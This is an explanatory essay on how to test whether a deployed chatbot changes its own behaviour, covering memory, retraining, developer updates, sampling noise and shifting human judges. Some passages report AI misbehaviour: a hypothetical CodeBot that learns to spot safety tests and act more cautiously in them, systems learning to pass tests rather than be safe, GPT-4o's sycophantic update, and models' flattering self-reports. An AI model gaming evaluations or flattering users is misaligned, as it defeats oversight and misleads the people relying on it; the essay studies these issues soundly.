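# Testing whether a deployed chatbot can change its own behaviour over time

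## What self-adaptation means for a model with fixed weights

Self-adaptation in a deployed chatbot is a lasting change in behaviour that the system itself makes in response to its own experience. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. A developer trains, tests and releases the model, and after that the numbers inside it, called weights, normally stay fixed. Somebody who has used a chatbot for months may still find that it answers differently. For example, it may use her first name, leave out explanations she once complained about, or agree with her more readily. Testing for self-adaptation means finding out whether such a difference is real and what caused it, including whether it arose inside the product or because an engineer at the company changed something. The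 difference may be in skill, such as what share of its tasks the chatbot solves, or in conduct, such as how often it refuses requests.

### Weights, context and stored memory

A language model is a network of simple units that pass signals to each other along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), an explainer in an AI news publication, gives the standard account, in which the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Before release, developers often train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which shapes how it behaves towards users. A user who tells the chatbot mid-conversation that it did a good job does not change the weights.

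Her remark does change the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next words. The context holds the newest message, the conversation so far, instructions that the developer wrote and the user usually does not see, and whatever else the surrounding software inserts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about two million tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 25 novels according to Transformer. A session is one conversation, from an empty context to its end. The model carries nothing over from one message to the next, so software adds each reply to the text so far and gives the model all of it again for the next turn. Stored memory is text or other data that the product keeps outside the weights and can bring into later sessions, such as a note that the user is vegetarian.

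*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation begins, evaluators examine the same model that the public gets, and their findings hold until the next version. To produce that version, the company gathers feedback, trains a successor, evaluates it, and then replaces the old model. Outsiders get little information about how often this happens.

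One line captures the arrangement:

output = f(input, context, stored memory; weights)

In this formula, the input is the newest message and the context is everything else the model reads in the current session. The quantities before the semicolon vary from one exchange to the next, while the weights, after it, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Suppose a user asks in a new session how tall Ben Nevis is, and the chatbot answers 4,413 feet. She asks for metric units, repeats the question, and gets 1,345 metres. The next day, in another new session, the question alone gets the metric answer, because the product has saved a note of her preference and now includes it in what the model reads. The context changed between the first two answers, and the stored memory had also changed by the next day. The weights were identical throughout, so behaviour can change while they stay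 fixed.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), represent everything that determines a system's replies, except the input, as a single state, z. After turn t of session s, the state is z(s,t), and the reply to an input x is drawn at random from a probability distribution, p(· | z(s,t), x). A change in behaviour is a change in this distribution, so two different answers to the same question do not establish that behaviour has changed. After each turn, an update mechanism computes the next state from the input, the reply and any feedback from the surroundings. In a frozen system, this mechanism does nothing, so z(s,t) equals the starting state z(0,0) for every turn and session, and all users get the same distribution of answers to the same input on any day. Such a system is called stateless, and one whose state changes with experience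 is called stateful. A chatbot with frozen weights is usually not a frozen system in this sense, because its context changes with every message and its stored memory may change too.

### Three places where a change can sit

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms of change by what changes. In-context change builds up over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. For example, if a user corrects the chatbot's spelling of her surname, it spells the name correctly for the rest of that session but gets it wrong again in the next one.

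In storage-based change, the system can write information to an external store and consult it later. For example, a user mentions in March that he is vegetarian, and when he asks for dinner ideas in a new chat in May, the suggestions contain no meat. This level also includes programs that edit files for their own later use, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

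Parameter-based change alters a system's parameters after release. These are mainly its weights, though Pacchiardi and colleagues also include the way its parts connect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift slightly whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the programmers are using different weights from the ones evaluators tested.

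A saved preference reaches the model as text in the context, so it is easy to misclassify. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sensibly classifies a memory by where it persists, whatever form it takes when used. Text that software fetches from a database is therefore external memory even while it is in the prompt. The paper also identifies a separate location for memory in the intermediate values that a model computes as it reads, which software can save and reload. A person typing into a chat window could not tell this kind of memory from the others.

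A chatbot can change at any combination of these levels. Storage and weight updates can also apply to one user or to all users. If users share a store, the chatbot may change its behaviour towards someone who has told it nothing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by its capabilities, which are the things it can do, and its propensities, which are the things it tends to do, such as refusing, being honest or adopting a certain tone. They distinguish both from factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, and from what they call affordances, which are tools, permissions and connections to other software. For example, a chatbot that gains web access can do more without having learned anything.

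### Three conditions and five cases

A system can change by any of these routes without causing the change itself. For example, an administrator can change a chatbot's answers by loading a company's manuals into its store, and an engineer can change them by retraining it. Self-adaptation is narrower and has three conditions.

- The change lasts beyond its cause. The behaviour is still different once the events that prompted it have left the context, which for a chatbot means in a new session.
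- The change results from the system's own experience, that is, from the conversations, tasks and feedback it has met in use.
- The system's own machinery makes the change. Machinery means the model together with the software around it that writes memories, edits files or runs updates.

People designed all of that machinery, which the last condition allows because it concerns only who carries out the particular change. Google Research's "sleep" method would meet this condition if a product ran it unattended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method moves information from use into long-term weights under human-defined training rules. The conditions also don't require improvement, so a chatbot that became more flattering because of its saved notes would count as having adapted, even though it changed for the worse.

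| Case | Lasts beyond its cause | From its own experience | Made by its own machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a correction for the rest of a chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieves a saved preference | Yes | Yes, if it came up in conversation | Yes, if the software saved it |
| Writes its own working notes | Yes, if the notes survive the session | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains itself | Yes, if the new weights stay in use | Yes, if the training material comes from use | Yes |
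| Its developer replaces it overnight | Yes | Perhaps | No |

The chatbot that follows a correction fails only the duration requirement. The user's message about her surname stays in the text that the model reads at every later turn, so it still affects the last reply. Removing the exchange from the transcript would probably bring back the old spelling. This is usually called in-context learning, which means doing a task better or differently because of what the context contains, with the weights unchanged. The line between in-context learning and self-adaptation is partly a convention. A session with room for two million tokens could run for weeks, and a correction from its first day might outlast many saved notes. In the open chat, though, the model is responding to the user's own words, whereas a saved note is something the system has made from them.

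Whether a saved preference counts as self-adaptation depends on who saved it. If the user typed "metric units" into a settings page, she configured the product. If the software picked the preference out of a conversation and stored it, all the conditions for self-adaptation hold. The change may still be slight. Knowing that a user is vegetarian alters the recipes and little else, and Pacchiardi and colleagues class this sort of change as factual knowledge. The same mechanism can also shift propensity, since a saved note that the user likes blunt answers could affect nearly every reply she gets.

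A system with fixed weights can most clearly qualify as self-adapting by keeping working notes. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, worked through 98 queries about one simulated computer-security incident while a larger one, GPT-5, monitored it and gave guidance. The system condensed these exchanges into short "Learning Pamphlets" and stored them. At the start of a later task, software retrieved the pamphlets closest to it in meaning and gave them to the model, without updating any weights. Whether this is self-adaptation depends on what counts as the system. If it is GPT-5-mini alone, an outside teacher helped to make the change, but if it is both models and their store, the system changed itself. No fact settles where to draw that boundary, so anyone who runs a test has to state it beforehand.

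A chatbot that retrains itself on what it encounters in use, and keeps running with the new weights, meets every condition. Actual demonstrations can fall short of this. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on one, not yet peer reviewed, in which an open model edited some of its own weights. However, the model practised on maths problems from a prepared pool, and every session started again from the original weights, so its changes did not accumulate.

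To a user, a chatbot that its developer replaced overnight may look just like one that retrained itself. The new version may even have been trained on her conversations, but staff at the company decided on the change and carried it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from continual learning, along with fine-tuning (additional training on chosen examples) that a user orders, because neither is continuous or autonomous. Some products are harder to classify. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types and has an update cycle of one and a half to two hours. If a person approves each update, the developer is still replacing the model, only faster. If nobody does, it is hard to say why the updating process should not count as part of the system.

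### Whether a longer input counts as a change

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the correction in an open chat as one level of continual learning, so their term is broader than self-adaptation. Other writers would not call either the correction or the saved preference learning.

The formula illustrates their case. One function f with one set of weights returns a different output because it has received a longer input. Addition likewise gives 5 for 2 and 3, and 6 for 2 and 4, without having learned anything. According to Transformer, learning is fundamentally the updating of weights, and a released model's weights do not update. When Claude seems to remember a user, the product has stored information about her in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file. The article compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on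 his body. But the article, like the field in general, uses "learn" inconsistently, since it also credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with first showing, in 2020, that language models can learn from text without fine-tuning.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They write that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*". They compare models with children, who choose what to attend to, switch between watching and trying things out, and have some sense of how well their learning is going. In current AI, human experts do this work by selecting the data, devising the training recipe, and rebuilding the model when it no longer suits its surroundings. Users who want different behaviour have to prompt or fine-tune the model. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are building systems that adapt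 while running, some through further training, but regard these as minor variations on a rigid design. A change in the weights would therefore not be enough for them. If a developer retrains a model overnight, the model has learned by Transformer's definition, but on their view the developer has done the learning for it. Because their objection concerns who runs the learning, it is closer to the condition about machinery than to any rule about weights.

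The opposing view is that self-adaptation should be judged by the whole product people use, in which a model, a memory store and some connecting software work together. If the product treats people differently in May than it did in March, then for them it has changed. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for learning during use, evaluates the whole system and accepts any combination of model and learning mechanism. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* claims that a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks can absorb feedback, refine its strategies and settle conflicts between old and new information through its memory, without changing the underlying model. European law also treats the system as the unit. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the European Commission's *Commission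 Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret as an optional capacity for self-learning that changes behaviour in use.

The argument from the fixed function is weak because it applies to the weights as well. A computer running a language model follows a fixed program that reads the weights from a file. If someone swaps the file, the same program returns different outputs because its input is different. By that reasoning, a retrained model has not changed either. Anyone who draws the boundary exactly at the weights needs a further reason for doing so.

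The system view has the opposite problem of counting too much as adaptation. Many products insert today's date into the context, so the chatbot's answer to "what day is it?" changes daily, which shouldn't count. The conditions on experience and duration exclude such cases. Stored records can also make a system seem more adaptive than it is. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* is optimistic about memory, but it criticises many agents for simply pasting old records back into the prompt, and argues that a memory should count as learning only when later actions improve. That standard is stricter than the one for self-adaptation, which includes changes for the worse, but it does exclude stored records that have no effect on behaviour.

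On balance, the whole system is a better unit for testing than the model alone, mostly because someone examining a commercial chatbot from outside cannot inspect its weights and can observe only what the whole product does. Finding where in the system a change occurred takes different evidence from showing that behaviour has changed.

Whatever we call the change, where it is stored affects how easily it can be removed and when it takes effect. Somebody can delete a harmful document from a store, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights. A change in the weights works without any lookup and may carry over to situations unlike the one that produced it, whereas a saved note affects the chatbot only when the software finds it. As the store grows, other entries can outrank an old note until the software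 no longer retrieves it, and the chatbot then returns to its earlier behaviour even though the note is still on file.

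## What a single session can and cannot show

Suppose a user is planning a trip with a chatbot, and it writes the 4th of July as 7/4. She tells it to put the day first. It apologises, writes 4/7, and keeps to that order for the remaining twenty replies. The transcript doesn't show that the chatbot learns, as she might conclude, or that it can't, as she might conclude if she has read that such models have fixed weights. At least four different systems could have produced the same transcript word for word.

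### One transcript, four systems

- The plain chatbot has fixed weights and no stored memory, so it has only the open conversation to go on.
- The note-keeping chatbot also has fixed weights, but its software saves a line such as "wants day before month" and inserts it into her later sessions.
- The self-training chatbot adjusts its weights when the session ends, in a copy of the model that only she uses.
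- The replaced chatbot works like the plain one until that night, when its developer installs a new version that happens to write the day first for everybody.

While the chat is open, all four systems have the correction in their context, which is enough to explain why every later reply complies. The user can't see what else a system does with the correction until it has left the context, so she has to open a new conversation and ask for something with a date in it, without repeating her instruction. The table shows the date order she would then see.

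| System | New chat an hour later | New chat the next day | Next day, saved notes erased | Next day, a stranger's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Month first | Month first | Month first | Month first |
| Note-keeping | Day first | Day first | Month first | Month first |
| Self-training | Day first | Day first | Day first | Month first |
| Replaced | Month first | Day first | Day first | Day first |

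Every pair of systems differs in at least one column. The chat an hour later distinguishes the note-keeping and self-training chatbots from the plain one and from the replaced one, whose new version hasn't arrived yet. The plain and replaced chatbots look alike until the next day. Erasing the notes distinguishes the note-keeping chatbot from the self-training one, because only the note-keeping chatbot goes back to its old habit. The stranger's account is a further check on the replaced chatbot, which now writes the day first even for people who never corrected it.

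These results depend on the details of the example. If the self-training chatbot pooled all its users' corrections in one set of weights and updated them overnight, its row would match the replaced chatbot's, and this user could not tell the two apart by chatting. Telling them apart would require the developer's records, or two copies of the system, only one of which had received the correction. Erasing the notes may also be harder than it looks, because a product can store material from past chats outside the notes it shows the user. Since replies vary at random, each cell in the table represents several attempts.

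### What one session leaves open

If the chatbot wrote the month first ten times before the correction and the day first twenty times after it, that session is enough to show that its behaviour changed within the conversation. But it can't show that the change will last or what mechanism, if any, is preserving it. A session in which nothing changes also can't show that the system is unable to change.

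Behaviour in one conversation can be a very poor guide to behaviour in the next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models questionnaires about how they intended to behave, then tasks that measured how they behaved. One task, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views. For this task, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation and −0.07 when they were in separate ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

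The models' questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour while it remained in the context. Someone who ran only the single-conversation version would have mistaken this effect for a stable trait of the model. Behaviour on a test of implicit bias, however, carried over almost perfectly (0.98). A tester can't tell from one session whether the behaviour observed is the kind that carries over.

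One well-controlled case of lasting change shows that a system can adapt, but a session without lasting change shows only that it didn't adapt that time. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower limit on a system's abilities but not an upper one. Pacchiardi and colleagues find the same imbalance in the evidence when they ask whether a learning system's path is predictable. Two runs that begin almost identically and end far apart prove that small differences can grow, but proving that they never do would require a guarantee covering every state the system could be in.

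Repeated sessions can still put a ceiling on how often lasting change happens. Let p be the share of sessions that leave a lasting change. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them in a row leave none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If 30 sessions produce no lasting change, the rate is probably below about 10%, and it takes 300 such sessions to bring the limit down to 1%. For a single session the approximation breaks down, and the exact formula gives a limit of 95%, so one uneventful session can't rule out a chatbot that adapts in nine sessions out of ten.

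Each of these trials needs a follow-up chat to check whether the change lasted, so 300 trials require at least 600 conversations. Keeping the trials independent is harder than running enough of them. If one person runs them all in one account, the trials share whatever the product has stored about that person, and a single update by the developer could affect every later trial.

The limit also applies only to the kind of session sampled. Three hundred corrections about dates don't show whether months of praise would make the chatbot more agreeable, and they wouldn't reveal a change that builds up too slowly to notice after any one session. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system can end up behaving well in every trial and still respond badly to some rare sequence of inputs. An attacker would look for that sequence, so a low rate in ordinary use gives little reassurance about attacks.

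### Asking the chatbot

Asking the chatbot whether it will remember is quicker than testing it, but less reliable. In the date example, any of the four systems could reply "I will remember this" or "I cannot learn from our conversations". The model generates its reply from its weights and the text in its context, which may not include any record of what the surrounding software saves.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of chat logs, includes a user who asked "do you remember our last convo?" The model replied that it could not. That may well have been true of that product, but the same answer could be false if it came from a product with stored memory.

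A chatbot can also save information without promising to remember it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, shows a user mentioning that he prefers work-life balance. The app then displays a notice that it has updated its saved memory, though he hadn't asked it to. Columbia Journalism Review reports a finding that the system created 96% of memories without an explicit instruction from the user. Such a notice is better evidence than a promise because it reports a specific act of saving, but it doesn't show that the saved memory will affect a later answer.

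*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) reports the most direct check on a chatbot's claims about its own memory. Ikeda and Ishikawa built a companion chatbot called Lita, ran it for about a month with nine colleagues, and compared its descriptions of itself with its users' opinions and its internal logs. Lita had one store for facts about each user, one for the user's habits, and one for a first-person account of how Lita was changing. In the last two, the software was supposed to recognise repeated observations, merge them, and give them more weight. It never did, because the matching step split text at spaces and the Japanese entries had none.

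The users could not see any of this. They rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale, which was reasonable because the store of facts worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at about the midpoint, although the store behind it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Only one of the nine agreed with the statement that Lita felt itself "changing and growing" through conversation. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that the working part of the memory raised users' ratings of the broken parts, but they acknowledge that they did not measure this. The ratings may not generalise, because there were only nine users and all of them worked with the builders. The logs are firmer evidence, and they show that a system can describe its own growth fluently when the process meant to produce that growth has never run.

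Other studies test whether models can describe their own behaviour, which matters because "I won't become more agreeable" is a claim about behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured rates. They used nine sets of tests and twelve models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The answers therefore seem to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Models also gave more flattering answers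 about themselves, rating harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This helped a little, but it also changed the behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. A chatbot that updates its own weights could have the same problem after every update.

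In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire for language models, in case earlier failures came from using personality tests designed for people. The models' answers still correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09 on average. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the question of adaptation because it asks models whether an edit to their prompt would change their answer. Their accuracy was measurable but far from perfect. In one case, two models said no, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622.

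Self-reports have some value. Contreras found a correlation of 0.40 for verbosity, and in experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, the link between what models reported about their honesty and how they behaved mostly held in a new conversation. But nobody can tell from the wording of a self-report whether it is accurate, so a claim like "I will remember this" is a reason to open a new chat and check.

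### Why a test result can expire

Even a careful check describes the system only as it was at the time. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that once a system learns while in use, earlier test results start to go out of date. Its example, again CodeBot, is hypothetical, so it only illustrates how this could happen.

CodeBot passes its pre-release safety tests by refusing to write malware and producing code that is secure by default. Over the next six months, it works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software vulnerabilities, and it learns more about how to exploit them. Other users, many of them professionals with legitimate work to do, object when it refuses requests. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise safety tests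 by their formal, systematic style and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. Repeating the original tests would then give the wrong result.

The Initiative compares this loss of validity to a half-life, but it gives no measured rate of decay and accepts that continual learning at scale has not reached the leading models. Its argument also covers only changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory features, which seems too narrow. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current tests assume a system behaves the same way over time and for every user, and stored memory is enough to make that assumption false. In the date example, the finding "writes the month first" stopped being true for one user of the note-keeping chatbot as soon as its software saved her preference.

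A system that learns from its interactions can also learn from tests, which complicates the obvious remedy of testing more often. The Initiative warns that such a system might learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safe.

### Whether the architecture already settles it

The programmer Simon Willison explained in 2024 that language models are best thought of as "stateless function calls", which nothing the user types can alter. Someone who understands them this way may see no need for an experiment to show that a chatbot doesn't learn from its chats.

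For some systems, comparing the files before and after a single conversation can rule out lasting change. This is possible when a person downloads a model's weights and runs them on her own computer with no memory store attached. If the weights file and the rest of the software are unchanged, and nothing else has saved the conversation, it cannot affect the next session. The rule of three provides weaker evidence because it can only put an upper limit on the rate of lasting change.

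Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" as two versions of the same mistake, which is failing to distinguish weights, context and stored memory. A company may also use conversation logs to train a later model. Lin rightly recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, but for most commercial chatbots only the company can answer fully. When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, an outsider can't inspect the weights or all of the stored memory, and may not know which version they are talking to, since the developer can change it without notice.

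A developer who knows the full design still cannot tell from it how large a change in behaviour will be, or in which direction. They may know that the product saves notes and inserts them into later chats, but not whether a note saying "prefers blunt answers" makes the chatbot contradict its user more often, or by how much. The system may also not work as designed. Lita's design specified that repeated observations would build up over time. This had never happened, but one of its builders missed the fault when reviewing the contents of its self-description store in April 2026, and it was discovered only in an audit four months later.

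## Why a chatbot can seem to change when it has not adapted

Suppose a woman has used the same chatbot since spring, and by autumn it agrees with her more readily and makes more arithmetic mistakes. She still sees the difference when she opens a new chat, so the text of the earlier conversation is not the cause. But her months of use may not be the cause either. The developer may have released a new version or rewritten the hidden instructions. She may have had a run of unlucky replies, or hit a fault on the company's servers. She may have started asking harder questions. Or the chatbot may answer exactly as it did in spring, and she has become harder to please. These causes would produce different patterns, so a tester can check for each.

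### Developer updates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of a developer update. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and receive its replies, so the researchers could put the same questions to each version.

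One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite and skipped the working, which cut its average reply from 638 characters to about 4. GPT-4 also gave helpful replies to fewer sensitive requests, 21% in March and 5% in June, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a news summary of the paper.

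Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, responded to an earlier version of the paper in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* That version had tested only prime numbers. A model that can't tell primes from composites would get full marks on such a test if it always answered "prime", and none if it always answered "composite". TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. They also distinguished a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts.

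GPT-4's score still drops on the revised test, which addresses the complaint about the questions by using equal numbers of primes and composites. So the March version did more than guess "prime", at least when it wrote out its working. But the revised results also support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider point. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead came from working that the June version no longer produced when given the same prompt. The test can't show whether rewording the prompt would have restored that working. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

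Whichever reading is right, the change was not self-adaptation, because OpenAI made it and anyone who used the June version got it.

A case from 2025 is easier to mistake for adaptation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had. OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of users' approval. Users' reactions therefore helped cause the change, but OpenAI trained and released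 the new version.

Someone who spent that week confiding in ChatGPT might well have thought it was warming to her. She could have checked by trying a new account, as in the date example, though one may not be enough because companies sometimes give different versions to different users at the same time. If the company offers dated versions through its API, a programmer can also request one and see whether the difference persists.

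### Random sampling and serving faults

Because replies vary at random, a run of good or bad luck can look like a change. Suppose a chatbot has always solved a certain kind of problem 80% of the time. Someone who gives it five such problems each week has a 33% chance of getting five right answers in any given week and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer. The chance that one week's score is perfect and the next week's is three or fewer, which would look like a decline, is about one in twelve.

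More attempts shrink the effect of chance. If the true success rate is p and a tester makes n independent attempts on each of two dates, the difference between the two measured rates will fall within this range about 95% of the time:

±1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 80%, that is about 11 percentage points with 100 attempts on each date and 3.5 points with 1,000.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, does not remove all the variation in a model's answers. At zero, the model should always choose the word it scores highest, but servers process requests in batches whose size changes with demand, and this slightly alters the arithmetic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) both cite research that identified this as the reason the same model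 can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A tester who makes all her spring attempts at a quiet hour and all her autumn attempts at a busy hour could mistake this variation for a change in the model, so she should spread both sets over the day.

Faults on the company's servers can do more damage. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. Such a fault can be hard to notice. Even if every affected reply had been wrong, a success rate of 80% would have fallen only to 67%, a drop barely distinguishable from chance variation with a hundred attempts on each date.

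A fault of this kind spoils only a minority of replies, whereas a saved preference should influence nearly every reply in which the software retrieves it. The tester should therefore look at the spread of replies as well as their average. The tester should also repeat the test later, since a fault usually ends when engineers repair it, regardless of what the user has told the chatbot.

### Changed prompts

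Another possible cause is a change to the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

System prompts may also have played some part in the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the withdrawal and found differences. That claim is unconfirmed, and OpenAI's own account concerns a training update, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change, if any, came from the system prompt.

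Harmless-looking instructions can also make a chatbot seem to change. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose from short lists of options, such as numbers or colours, and recorded how often each model picked each one. They then altered the settings and tested whether the pattern of choices differed statistically. Under minor alterations, such as a neutral system prompt or a tighter length limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still matched its earlier pattern in at least 69% of trials per setting, but some other models often failed to match theirs. Larger alterations included a persona, a long passage of neutral text, and an instruction to prefer a certain position in the list. Under these, GPT-6 Sol never matched its earlier pattern, although the same model was answering throughout.

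Users also change their prompts as they learn what a chatbot can do. In the prime-number test, adding the step-by-step instruction raised the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4 from 59.6% to 84.0%, so a user who began adding it would have seen a 24-point improvement even though the model had not changed.

A tester can check whether her own questions caused an apparent change by using probes, which are fixed questions or tasks given repeatedly to measure behaviour over time. She saves the exact wording on the first day and sends it again later in a new chat. Through an API she can also supply the same system prompt each time, which the chat app does not allow. If the chatbot seemed to behave differently in autumn than in spring, but the difference disappears when she resends her spring questions, it probably came from changes in her questions.

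### Changed judges

Willison (2023) doubted claims that GPT-4 was getting worse. He thought it more likely that people were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether the people judging chatbots change, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

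The votes run from May 2023 to 14 August 2024, so the study doesn't cover more recent judges or models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only the votes in which both models had fixed versions, either dated releases from companies or models whose weights anyone can download. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because the model behind the name could change. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

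Their main calculation compares each pair only with itself at other times:

probability of "both are bad" = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

The term α(pair) accounts for how good the two models are, and β is the average monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with an average share of 17.1%. For 2024 alone, it was 1.91 points. Visitors judged fourteen pairs often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

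Visitors' preferences between the two replies held steadier. Among decisive votes, which favour one reply over the other, the stronger model's share showed a trend of 0.00 points a month in 2024 (standard error 0.13). It had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when the site had few votes and a small set of early models. A simple model of a vote explains how the verdicts can become harsher while the preferences stay put. Let q(A) and q(B) be the quality that the visitor perceives in each reply, and r the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" when

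max(q(A), q(B)) < r

If r rises, more pairs of replies fall short, but the better reply is still the better one.

A steady preference is not enough to show that the judges changed, since the same result could come from both models getting worse together or from harder questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked both possibilities. After they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompt, the rise was still 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. For pairs of downloadable models it was 2.12, so unannounced updates by the big companies can't be the whole explanation. Changes to the website didn't account for it either. The main limitation is that the log omits the text of the prompts, so they could not compare verdicts on identical questions.

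An identifier derived from each voter's network address made it possible to follow individual voters, roughly. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same models rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, based on only 11,642 votes. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, so voters growing tired of the site doesn't explain the whole rise.

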